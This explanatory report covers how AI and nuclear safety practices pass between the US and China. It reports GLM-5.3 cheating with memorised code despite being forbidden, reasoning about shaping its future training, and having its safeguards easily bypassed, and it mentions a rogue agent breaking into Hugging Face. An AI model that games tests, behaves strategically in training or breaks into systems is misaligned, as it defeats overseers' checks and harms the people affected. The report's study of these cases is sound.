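Some researchers in the two countries also test their safety tools on each other's data. In 2023, researchers at Peking University released BeaverTails, a dataset in which people had judged about 334,000 answers to risky questions, using 14 categories of harm. A year later, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released WildGuard, a filter model that flags harmful chatbot conversations, and tested it partly on BeaverTails. In 2025, Alibaba released its own filter model, Qwen3Guard, and tested it on both BeaverTails and the Allen Institute's test set. In this small field, researchers in the two countries therefore at least partly share a definition of a harmful answer.

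Tests of dangerous abilities also spread between the two countries, mostly from the United States to China. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gives the model's scores on CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. CyberGym tests whether a model can find security flaws, and ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The card also lists ExploitBench scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 32.2 for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI reported 24 and 32 percent for the same models. Z.ai may have taken these two older scores from someone else's published results, but a Chinese company and two Western governments still used the same test of hacking ability and reported matching scores.

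The card also contains some of the know-how that testers usually keep to themselves. Z.ai explains that it deleted a project's version history so that the model couldn't look up the solution, and blocked all but a few websites. On two other tests, it replaced the automatic checks for cheating because they had been rejecting honest work. These notes could save an engineer in another country weeks of work. Z.ai even ran many of the tests inside Claude Code, a coding tool made by Anthropic, which refuses to sell its services in China.

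But public tests lose value as models train on them. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in roughly 80 percent of the successful attempts Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. It repeatedly did the same in separate tests that forbade it. Irregular had also seen closed models use remembered code. Testers respond by keeping their best material private, as CAISI does with its hijacking test and its lists of dangerous biology questions. Chinese developers can read CAISI's results but can't run these tests themselves before a release, when a bad result would be most useful.

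### Outside tests of Chinese models

Open weights let foreigners inspect a model whether or not its developer cooperates. In autumn 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from its task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 did much better, holding out longer than other open-weight models when CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, though not as long as closed American ones. The two models come from different companies, so the better result doesn't show that anyone responded to CAISI's criticism.

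GLM-5.2 is weaker at refusing to help with hacking. It refused requests that sounded malicious, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack with no reason given. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

Several organisations then tested GLM-5.3. In Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, the model refused nothing and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 percent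 of the time, but all failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has campaigned for tighter controls on China, but Irregular's results are consistent with these findings. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test, which found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

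Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London, were reading GLM-5.3's reasoning in routine tests when they happened to notice that the model sometimes considered how its actions might affect later training (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). In some examples, it reasoned that bad behaviour now could be reinforced and become more likely in future models. The goals it was protecting seemed to be ones its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep those goals, and act on them after release.

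The discovery depended on being able to read the model's reasoning. American companies usually hide the full reasoning of their best models, as OpenAI began doing in 2024, partly for competitive advantage by its own account. Outsiders can therefore study this behaviour more easily in a Chinese open model than in most American models, but they still see only the finished model. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of the model trying to work out what would earn a reward in training, but only Z.ai has the training records that could confirm this. Højmark and Newman urge developers who find such reasoning during training to say so publicly.

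These tests give Chinese developers free information about their models' weaknesses but much less pressure to act on it. Z.ai did not immediately answer when Reuters asked about Irregular's findings, and CAISI has no power to delay a Chinese release. Foreign customers might have more influence, since Z.ai wants their business, but low prices and good performance have already attracted many of them. Hugging Face, an American company, even used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July.

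### Z.ai's two-week delay

The best example of a release practice passing between the two countries involves two companies that shared no files or owner. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners would get access first, and the most sensitive functions would stay limited to verified users.

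Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's announcement echoed the language of Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights. Z.ai could have had the idea independently, but the timing and wording make imitation more likely, and Z.ai could have learned everything it needed from Anthropic's website.

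Z.ai's version was weaker than the original. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using their strongest hacking models. Once the weights were public, Z.ai could no longer enforce its verified-user limits on anyone running a private copy. The extra two weeks also didn't produce safeguards that could withstand Anthropic's simple techniques. Z.ai also had a commercial reason for the announcement, because a safety delay makes a model sound powerful and the company was presenting GLM-5.3 as an open alternative to Mythos.

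Still, a Chinese company had publicly accepted that hacking ability can be a reason to delay a release, and this could become a norm if its competitors accept it too. American developers have a strong interest in such a norm, because holding back their own models has only a short-lived effect if Chinese companies don't do the same. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, but Anthropic judged that a comparable open model had arrived within five months. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

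### Distillation

Chinese models also learn from American ones through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. The American companies oppose this. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

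Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between the two countries has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

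People also disagree about how well the copies perform. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

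Distillation might copy a model's caution along with its abilities. A model trained on thousands of Claude's refusals would probably learn to refuse. But a company that wants to improve its model's programming will ask programming questions, and it has every reason to discard any refusals. American companies also block many dangerous requests with separate filters, which a rival can't copy by training on the answers that get through.

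Ordinary training data can even weaken a model's existing refusals, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). In one experiment, they trained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. The share of harmful requests that Llama 2 fulfilled rose from under 1 percent to about 16 percent. This was small-scale distillation, and it made Llama 2 less safe even though the OpenAI model had its own safeguards.

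*Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. The researchers told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. If caution spread this way, a Chinese company could pick it up by accident. But the effect generally failed unless both models had started from the same base model, and the big Chinese developers train their own.

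None of these experiments tested a leading Chinese model, and outsiders don't know what data the accused companies used. The evidence suggests that distillation passes on useful skills far more reliably than safety behaviour. It doesn't teach safety practices to the company using it, because answers to programming questions don't reveal how Anthropic tests a model or decides to release it. Stopping distillation would therefore do little to reduce shared safety practice. Efforts to stop it could do some harm, however, if more companies hide their models' reasoning and leave outside researchers with less to study.

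### Linux and the reach of sanctions

Sanctions can affect who maintains an open project, even though anyone may copy its code. Linux is an open project whose operating system runs most of the world's servers. Its maintainers each review changes to a part of the system and decide which to accept. In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, removed about a dozen people, most with Russian email addresses, from the list of maintainers. He cited "various compliance requirements" and said they could return if they supplied enough documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, defended the decision.

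James Bottomley, another senior developer, later explained that people could not be maintainers if their employer was on the US Treasury's main sanctions list or was owned by a company on it. Much of the project's infrastructure and many of its developers are in the United States, so the project had to follow American law. The removed maintainers' earlier code stayed in Linux, and they could still download the whole system. But they lost the authority to judge other people's work, along with the regular technical discussions that come with it.

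A shared safety test could split in the same way. Chinese engineers would keep their copies of the code but lose their say in what counts as a pass, and each country might then change its own version. This hasn't happened to the main Chinese AI developers, because the American restrictions on them are mostly of other kinds. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025, yet it still publishes its models on Hugging Face. Export rules generally don't cover software that is already public, so an American engineer can post a test for everyone, including Z.ai, but might need a licence to privately help Z.ai's staff run it.

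## What Cold War scientific exchange did for nuclear safety

During the Cold War, American weapons scientists could describe some safety devices in public, but secrecy laws stopped them from showing Soviet engineers how to build those devices into a warhead. An AI engineer faces a similar limit if she can publish a safety test but might need a licence to help Z.ai run it. The weapons scientists' contacts with Soviet and later Chinese scientists lasted for decades, so they provide a much longer record than AI does of what exchange between rivals can do for safety.

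The Cold War offers little evidence about the effect of investment, because the American and Soviet economies had few corporate ties to cut. The Soviet state owned the country's industry and let foreign companies buy into joint ventures only from 1987. No American fund could have owned part of a Soviet weapons laboratory or put a director on its board. Scientists achieved what they did by meeting without any investment behind them, so the Cold War cannot show what investment would have added.

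### Pugwash and the scientific academies

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. It grew into a regular series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders. Scientists were supposed to attend as individuals and not speak for their governments, so Pugwash was an early Track II dialogue.

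Before the Pugwash conferences began in 1957, American and Soviet scientists had almost no way to talk to each other about nuclear weapons. People who met at Pugwash began to see each other elsewhere, and from 1964 a smaller group organised by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty held private meetings with Soviet scientists. The two countries' academies of sciences had started exchanging researchers in 1959, and in the early 1980s they added regular talks on arms control. The governments also set up exchanges, including under a 1973 agreement on peaceful atomic energy that the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* mentions as a precedent.

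Participants at Pugwash mostly discussed policy, including which weapons made war more likely and how each country could check that the other was keeping its promises. They seldom taught each other how to make a weapon safer. The closest equivalent in AI would be a meeting about which dangerous abilities should stop a model's release, rather than a lesson in how to test for them.

### How much Pugwash shaped the treaties

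The 1963 test ban shows how hard it is to credit scientists with a treaty. Underground nuclear tests can look like earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for visits. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John Kennedy accepting three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

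The idea had gone from a conference to a head of government in three months. But the Americans wanted more inspections, and the governments settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Underground tests stayed legal, so the treaty did not need the black boxes, the scientists' best-known proposal. The scientists may still have helped to keep the negotiations going.

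In his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, gives the scientists a good deal of credit. A favourable review in *Physics Today* praises his detailed account of how Khrushchev's approach to the test ban developed. His case is probably stronger on missile defence than on the test ban, because Pugwash scientists spread an argument against missile defence that Soviet leaders eventually acted on.

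By the early 1960s, some American scientists thought that defences against nuclear missiles would make war more likely. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival would build more missiles to get past the defences. In a crisis, each country would also have a reason to strike first, because its defences would then face only the missiles the other had left. Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash meeting in India in January 1964.

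Soviet scientists did not immediately accept that each country should stay able to retaliate against the other. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) notes that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after several informal meetings with Americans. Two of the Americans who knew him thought those meetings had changed his mind. Some of the Soviet scientists had direct access to Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev that October, and to other leaders who decided on arms control. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each of them to two defended sites.

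Other factors could explain the treaty. In June 1967, three years after the scientists' meetings, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin was still telling President Lyndon Johnson that missile defence was morally better than attack. The United States then began building its own missile defence, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to trade away theirs whether or not they believed the Americans' theory. The Soviet system around Moscow also had serious technical weaknesses, so Soviet leaders had less to lose by limiting it.

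Much of the written evidence comes from people who had a reason to claim success. A presentation hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quotes a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. He credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban, the missile defence treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he wrote the report to persuade the Soviet government to keep supporting the group. The archives may not settle the question either. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes from Russian Peace and Democracy, reports that Evangelista had found less in them than one might hope.

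Critics in the United States called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners thought it served Western imperialism. Historians have since argued more carefully that governments could influence the scientists as easily as the scientists influenced them. Gordon Barrett found that the Chinese government controlled its Pugwash delegation to pursue its own interests. American delegates were not fully independent either, and at times kept in close touch with the White House. That contact probably made them more useful, since a government is more likely to listen to delegates it trusts.

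There is fairly good evidence that Pugwash changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, but weaker evidence that those scientists changed what their leaders did. Twenty years after Evangelista's book, Lodovica Clavarino still suggested Pugwash's effect on military policy as a subject for further research.

### The secret biological weapons programme

Millionshchikov's list of successes also included the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made vaccines and medicines. It came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of whom worked on weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an internationally respected biochemist who became vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had urged the country's leaders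 to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

The programme grew while Soviet scientists attended Pugwash meetings and academy exchanges. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who took part in Pugwash and had long campaigned against biological weapons, found this explanation plausible. In 1988 he helped bring Soviet doctors to the United States to present it. He could not take a team to Sverdlovsk until 1992, and their investigation traced the deaths to the plant.

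Western governments learned how large the programme was from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Thirty years of scientific meetings had not revealed its size. Most Soviet scientists who travelled abroad probably knew little about the programme, and those who knew could not admit it. Friendly contact may even have made the story about the meat easier to believe. The convention had no inspections, so Western scientists could not check what their colleagues told them.

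Scientific exchange can teach a precaution to someone who wants it, but it is a poor way to make anyone give something up. A lock on a nuclear weapon protects the government that installs it, because no government wants its own officers to be able to fire the weapon without orders. Obeying the Biological Weapons Convention, however, would have meant giving up weapons that the Soviet military wanted. Similarly, an AI developer may be glad to learn a better method of finding flaws in its model and still refuse to delay a profitable release.

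### Why some weapon locks were easy to share

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The first ones resulted from a visit to Europe in December 1960, when members of the US Congress found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear weapons with very little to stop an unauthorised launch. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who went with them, helped promote a lock as the solution. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

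American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, since a Soviet officer acting without orders could have destroyed an American city. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the chief lawyer at the Defense Department, described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The early locks were so simple that a Soviet engineer could work out how to make one just from hearing that the Americans had put a coded switch in the arming circuit. It is hard to tell how much the speech influenced Soviet designs.

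Later locks were much harder to explain. Engineers put them deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them, and some would disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. A lock also had to withstand a fire or a crash without letting the weapon arm, and still work reliably when the president gave the order. Fully explaining where such a lock goes requires describing the parts around it, which might help the other country build a better warhead or defeat the lock on a stolen American one.

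*Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) argues that this technical difference does much to explain when the United States shared safety technology with its rivals. A government can explain a simple device in a speech or a document, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which has to be taught without giving away secrets. Ding thinks that engineers can do this only if they have already worked together for some time.

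Engineers who have repeatedly visited each other's laboratories know roughly what the other side already understands, so they can avoid saying more than they need to. They also learn which questions will make a colleague stop talking. When a test goes wrong, they can look at the equipment together instead of guessing from a manual. The country receiving help also has to trust that help. Officials in Pakistan, for example, worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable Pakistan's weapons.

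American and Russian engineers found a way around both problems. *Technical Cooperation in U.S* (Pregenzer, 2011) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, worked with a Russian institute on a system for monitoring warheads in storage and during transport. The Russians built the system entirely from Russian technology, so Russia did not have to trust an American device and the Americans did not have to hand one over. The Russians tested the system in a simulated storage site, and engineers from both countries evaluated the design and the results. The work ended in December 2008, just before a planned test of the whole system.

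### Ding's four cases

Ding compares four decisions about sharing safety technology.

| Country and years | Technology | Earlier work between weapons engineers | Relations with Washington | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Almost none | Very hostile | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Limited | Mixed | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Almost none | Poor, then close after September 2001 | Withheld |
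| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Extensive | Good at first, then worse | Shared |

The rival explanation, that governments help their friends, fails in the Soviet case because McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban missile crisis. It also fits Pakistan poorly. Pakistan became an important American partner after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the United States gave it equipment and training to guard its nuclear sites but withheld its advanced locks.

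Perhaps governments share when the danger is greatest. The collapse of the Soviet Union left Russia with thousands of warheads and unpaid scientists, which alarmed American officials far more than anything in China did. This may explain much of why the United States shared more with Russia than with China. But in late 2001 American officials also feared that terrorists might get a Pakistani weapon, and the United States still didn't give Pakistan the advanced locks.

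Law is a better explanation for Pakistan. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the countries it recognizes as nuclear powers from helping others make nuclear weapons, and it does not recognize Pakistan as one. American lawyers worried that sharing locks would break this rule. Ding's theory also predicts what happened in Pakistan, so the case is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

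The Russian case is the best support for his theory, because the contact came before the sharing. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured underground explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1992 the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories began visiting each other. In 1994 the governments signed their agreement on warhead safety and security, which would have been hard to carry out between people who had never met. It covered accidents such as fires, ageing explosives, storage and devices that show whether anyone has tampered with a warhead.

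Ding has only four cases. In none of them did the United States share a complex technology without earlier contact, but that may be because the same political hostility prevented both the contact and the sharing. The history of American cooperation with China allows a closer look at this possibility.

### How the American and Chinese weapons laboratories came together

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) gives the fullest account of this history. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the exchange, so he has excellent first-hand knowledge of what happened but is not neutral about whether it was worthwhile.

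The relationship began by chance at a reception in Washington in January 1979, when a Chinese physicist asked Agnew, then director of Los Alamos, what he was interested in. Agnew answered "defense science", without knowing that the man, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb. In the early 1980s, after leaving Los Alamos, Agnew became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links. Agnew supported the request and took it to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

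The treaty was a weak reason for refusing China. It counts any country that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as a nuclear power, and China had done so in 1964. Its ban on helping other countries make weapons therefore didn't apply to China as it did to Pakistan, although American secrecy laws might have prohibited the help. The United States could also have offered a simple lock of the kind McNaughton had described twenty years earlier.

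Cooperation on civilian nuclear material went better. From 1984, American laboratories taught Chinese scientists how to measure and track uranium and plutonium so that any theft would be noticed. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories. Hecker says they formed the foundation of China's system for accounting for nuclear material, which they first applied at two power plants.

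Safety on the military side needed more improvement. When Hecker visited a former weapons institute near Beijing in March 1994, he found that its safety and security practices were "lax or non-existent". His team at Los Alamos concluded that China relied mostly on careful handling to keep its warheads safe. China apparently hadn't designed its warheads to prevent a nuclear explosion if their ordinary explosives went off by accident. It also did not seem to use explosives that resist going off in a fire or a crash.

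In July 1994 the State Department approved an exchange between the weapons laboratories, and that October Hecker visited the main Chinese one, in Mianyang. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on the safety and security of warheads. US officials refused because they worried about espionage and about Chinese help to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. They limited the exchange to subjects such as securing nuclear material, export controls and treaty verification, and a group from six parts of the US government oversaw it. Civilian institutes in both countries joined, and the Los Alamos scientists lost much of their close contact with Chinese weapons designers.

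The exchange still produced useful joint projects, which began in 1997 after a series of workshops. In June 1998 the two countries held a week-long demonstration in Beijing to show Chinese officials and nuclear managers how alarms, measurements and record-keeping could work together to protect nuclear material. Hecker and his colleagues hoped that success would eventually lead back to warhead safety.

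### How the Cox Report ended the exchange

A dispute about American companies set off the events that ended the exchange. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted an independent review before they would cover more launches, and Loral's engineers led one and gave their findings to the Chinese. A rocket that can reliably carry a satellite has much in common with one that can carry a warhead, and in 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether Loral and another company, Hughes, had helped China's missile programme. Loral later settled with the government for $14 million, and Hughes for $32 million.

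The Loral case shows that a corporate tie can transfer safety know-how. Loral helped find the cause of an accident because it had satellites to launch and insurers to satisfy, and no scientific exchange was involved. But advice that could prevent another crash could also improve a missile. The case suggests that companies could spread AI safety practice too, but with a similar risk.

The Cox committee widened its investigation to the weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence that China held detailed information about an advanced American warhead, the W-88. The committee concluded in a secret report, completed in January 1999, that China had stolen American warhead designs. In March a New York Times story about a breach at Los Alamos caused a political uproar. The government fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory, and held him in solitary confinement before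 his trial. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, which Hecker thinks understated how serious his security violations were.

A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence and reached a more moderate conclusion. It found that China had obtained secret warhead information by spying, and that this had probably sped up parts of its programme. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also recommended a separate assessment of contacts between the laboratories, because those contacts might be valuable for safety.

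Neither government took that advice. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact, but the Chinese government made the final break, cutting off the Energy Department's laboratories altogether in response to accusations in Washington. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) also attributes the suspension to China's military nuclear organisations.

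### What was lost and what came back

The two countries came close to restoring the exchange in 2004, when General Qian Shaojun, the head of China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to agree that it had been legal, but not that it had been beneficial. Qian insisted on both. The Cox Report had embarrassed Chinese weapons scientists as well as American ones, because it led many people in China to believe that their famous scientists had merely copied stolen designs.

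Civilian cooperation recovered without the letter. The American nuclear regulator had kept working with its Chinese counterpart throughout, and in 2005 the two countries held a second demonstration of how to protect nuclear material. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved security at 11 facilities with radioactive material that a terrorist could have used. Pacific Forum reports that they also worked to strengthen China's regulations and inspections. By 2011, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2011), every Chinese nuclear facility had a suggestion box, and the authorities gave an annual prize for the best ideas. In this small way, managers were asking ordinary workers to take security seriously, which is how a practice becomes a norm.

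The largest result was a training centre near Beijing. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to it in January 2011, and it opened in 2016. Pregenzer says the plans for its testing facilities drew largely on those at Sandia. People from across the region now train there to detect intruders, stop smugglers and respond to attacks.

Universities replaced part of the contact between weapons scientists. From 2014, Stanford University ran workshops with Chinese nuclear experts, paid for mostly by American foundations. Participants discussed how terrorists might use radioactive material and how to respond to North Korea's weapons programme. To avoid giving away sensitive technology, they worked on describing threats and deciding what a security system should do, and left each country to design its own equipment. China restricted its experts' foreign travel after 2013, so the Americans usually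 went to Beijing. COVID-19 interrupted the programme in 2020.

Warhead safety never became a joint project. That matters because the armed forces control most of China's weapons-grade material, according to China-US Focus. Hecker believes that Chinese weapons sites still benefited by learning from the country's civilian institutes. But he also says that the Americans are not sure how much of the civilian progress reached the military sites, since they lost direct contact with those sites. His uncertainty is safer to rely on than his belief, because nobody outside China can easily check whether the weapons sites benefited.

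China also made warheads safer without American help. In July 1996, while the laboratory exchange was still at the workshop stage, China claimed to have tested a warhead with explosives that resist accidents. Hecker's team suspected as early as 1994 that Russia had helped China with locks. The Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories began cooperating in the early 1990s and were still doing so in 2020. So China still had a partner after the American tie was cut, but from what is publicly known, its work with Russia was mainly about weapons science and much less about security.

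The United States lost knowledge as well. American scientists had been inside China's weapons laboratories and knew the people who ran them. After 1999 they relied mostly on intelligence, publications and occasional meetings. In the following decades China built a modern weapons laboratory system and increased its arsenal to perhaps 600 warheads, while Americans had few chances to ask the people involved how they kept those warheads safe.

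Critics of the exchange could argue from Hecker's own account that it helped China design weapons. He thinks Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets. Scientists who returned from the United States brought back better experimental discipline and a habit of checking computer models against experiments, which are useful for both safety and weapons design. Hecker argues that China would have built its arsenal anyway, and that it relied mainly on its own scientists. He is probably right that the exchange was not essential, but it may still have helped China's weapons program.

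### Engineers and politics

Hecker's account complicates Ding's theory because officials, rather than engineers, made most of the important decisions. Officials refused China's request for locks in the early 1980s, before the laboratories cooperated much. In the 1990s they also kept warhead safety off the agenda when scientists on both sides wanted to discuss it. If politicians decide how much contact engineers may have, political hostility may be the real reason for both the lack of contact and the withholding of technology.

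The two accounts are compatible if politicians decide whether engineers may work together, and that work determines whether they can share anything complicated. A government that has prevented contact for ten years can't share an advanced safety system when it becomes frightened, because its engineers don't know what the other side understands or how to help without revealing secrets. Politicians can approve or refuse the sharing of a simple technology at any time, which is why the Soviet Union could hear about locks in 1962 and China could still be refused them twenty years later. Contact seems necessary for sharing complex safety technology, but politicians must also approve it.

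Scientific exchange carried a greater risk of strengthening a rival with China than with Russia, however well the engineers knew each other. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China had carried out about 45. American and Russian scientists therefore met more or less as equals, whereas a Chinese scientist had more to learn from almost any conversation. Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones, so the gap in AI looks more like the one with Russia, though American developers could also lose such a short lead more easily.

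RAND would rather discuss incident reporting with China than cooperate on technical work, but it also concludes from the history of weapon locks that a record of contact between experts can be critical for later cooperation. These views are hard to reconcile. If Ding is right, meetings about reporting rules will not prepare engineers to share a difficult test in an emergency. The engineers would first have to practise on something technical but harmless, as American and Chinese scientists did with nuclear material.

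### The July 2026 meeting

Washington is again suspicious of such contacts. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report. Official talks on nuclear security have stopped, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

Experts from the two countries still meet. On July 28 and 29, 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations held a Track II dialogue at the training centre that the countries built together. One of the Chinese organisations was the state body that runs the centre. The dialogue has taken place several times since 2018, and its three main subjects this time were AI, new kinds of reactor and international rules.

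Simon Thorpe of NTI reports that the participants saw uses for AI in tracking nuclear material and in testing security against realistic threats. They worried about cyberattacks, AI mistakes and staff relying too much on AI. They agreed that people must stay involved whenever a nuclear facility uses AI to make decisions, and that countries developing nuclear power should make training in AI safety a priority. They also said nuclear facilities should always be off limits to military attack.

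These principles are sensible, but they don't bind either government. A two-day meeting also can't replace the long laboratory stays of the 1980s and 1990s, when Chinese scientists learned to measure nuclear material by working beside people who already knew how. But it keeps some of those people in touch, in a building with equipment that people from both countries know how to use.

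## How nuclear operators and airlines shared safety practice across borders

Governments often stopped weapons scientists from meeting. Nuclear power companies and airlines needed less permission, and they have shared safety practices between rival countries for decades. They are the best evidence that ties between companies can spread safety practices, though most of those ties were memberships, equipment sales and partnerships, not shareholdings.

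### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 hurt nuclear companies that had nothing to do with Soviet reactors. Italians turned against nuclear power in a referendum the next year, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its plants, which used Western designs. Operators elsewhere could see that an accident at someone else's plant might end their own business.

Executives of nuclear operators met in Paris in October 1987 to plan an association for sharing experience, and 144 companies signed its charter in 1989, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. The new World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) held its first meeting in Moscow that May, six months before the Berlin Wall fell. WANO says its members now run more than 460 reactors.

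WANO began with visits between plants, and within two years staff from every Soviet nuclear plant had visited a plant in the West and Western staff had visited every Soviet plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Many of these plants continued to work together in pairs. Their reactors often had little in common, but staff on both sides had to run a control room at night, plan maintenance and train new operators.

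### How a peer review works

WANO's main tool is the peer review, which it copied from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the association American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A team of experienced people from other companies visits a plant and watches its staff at work. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, explain that the reviewers look for differences between what they see and the standards of the plant or the wider industry. They discuss each observation until they agree on how much it matters, then group the observations into findings and recommendations. The reviewers rely heavily on tacit knowledge from having done the same jobs themselves. They also take good ideas back to their own companies.

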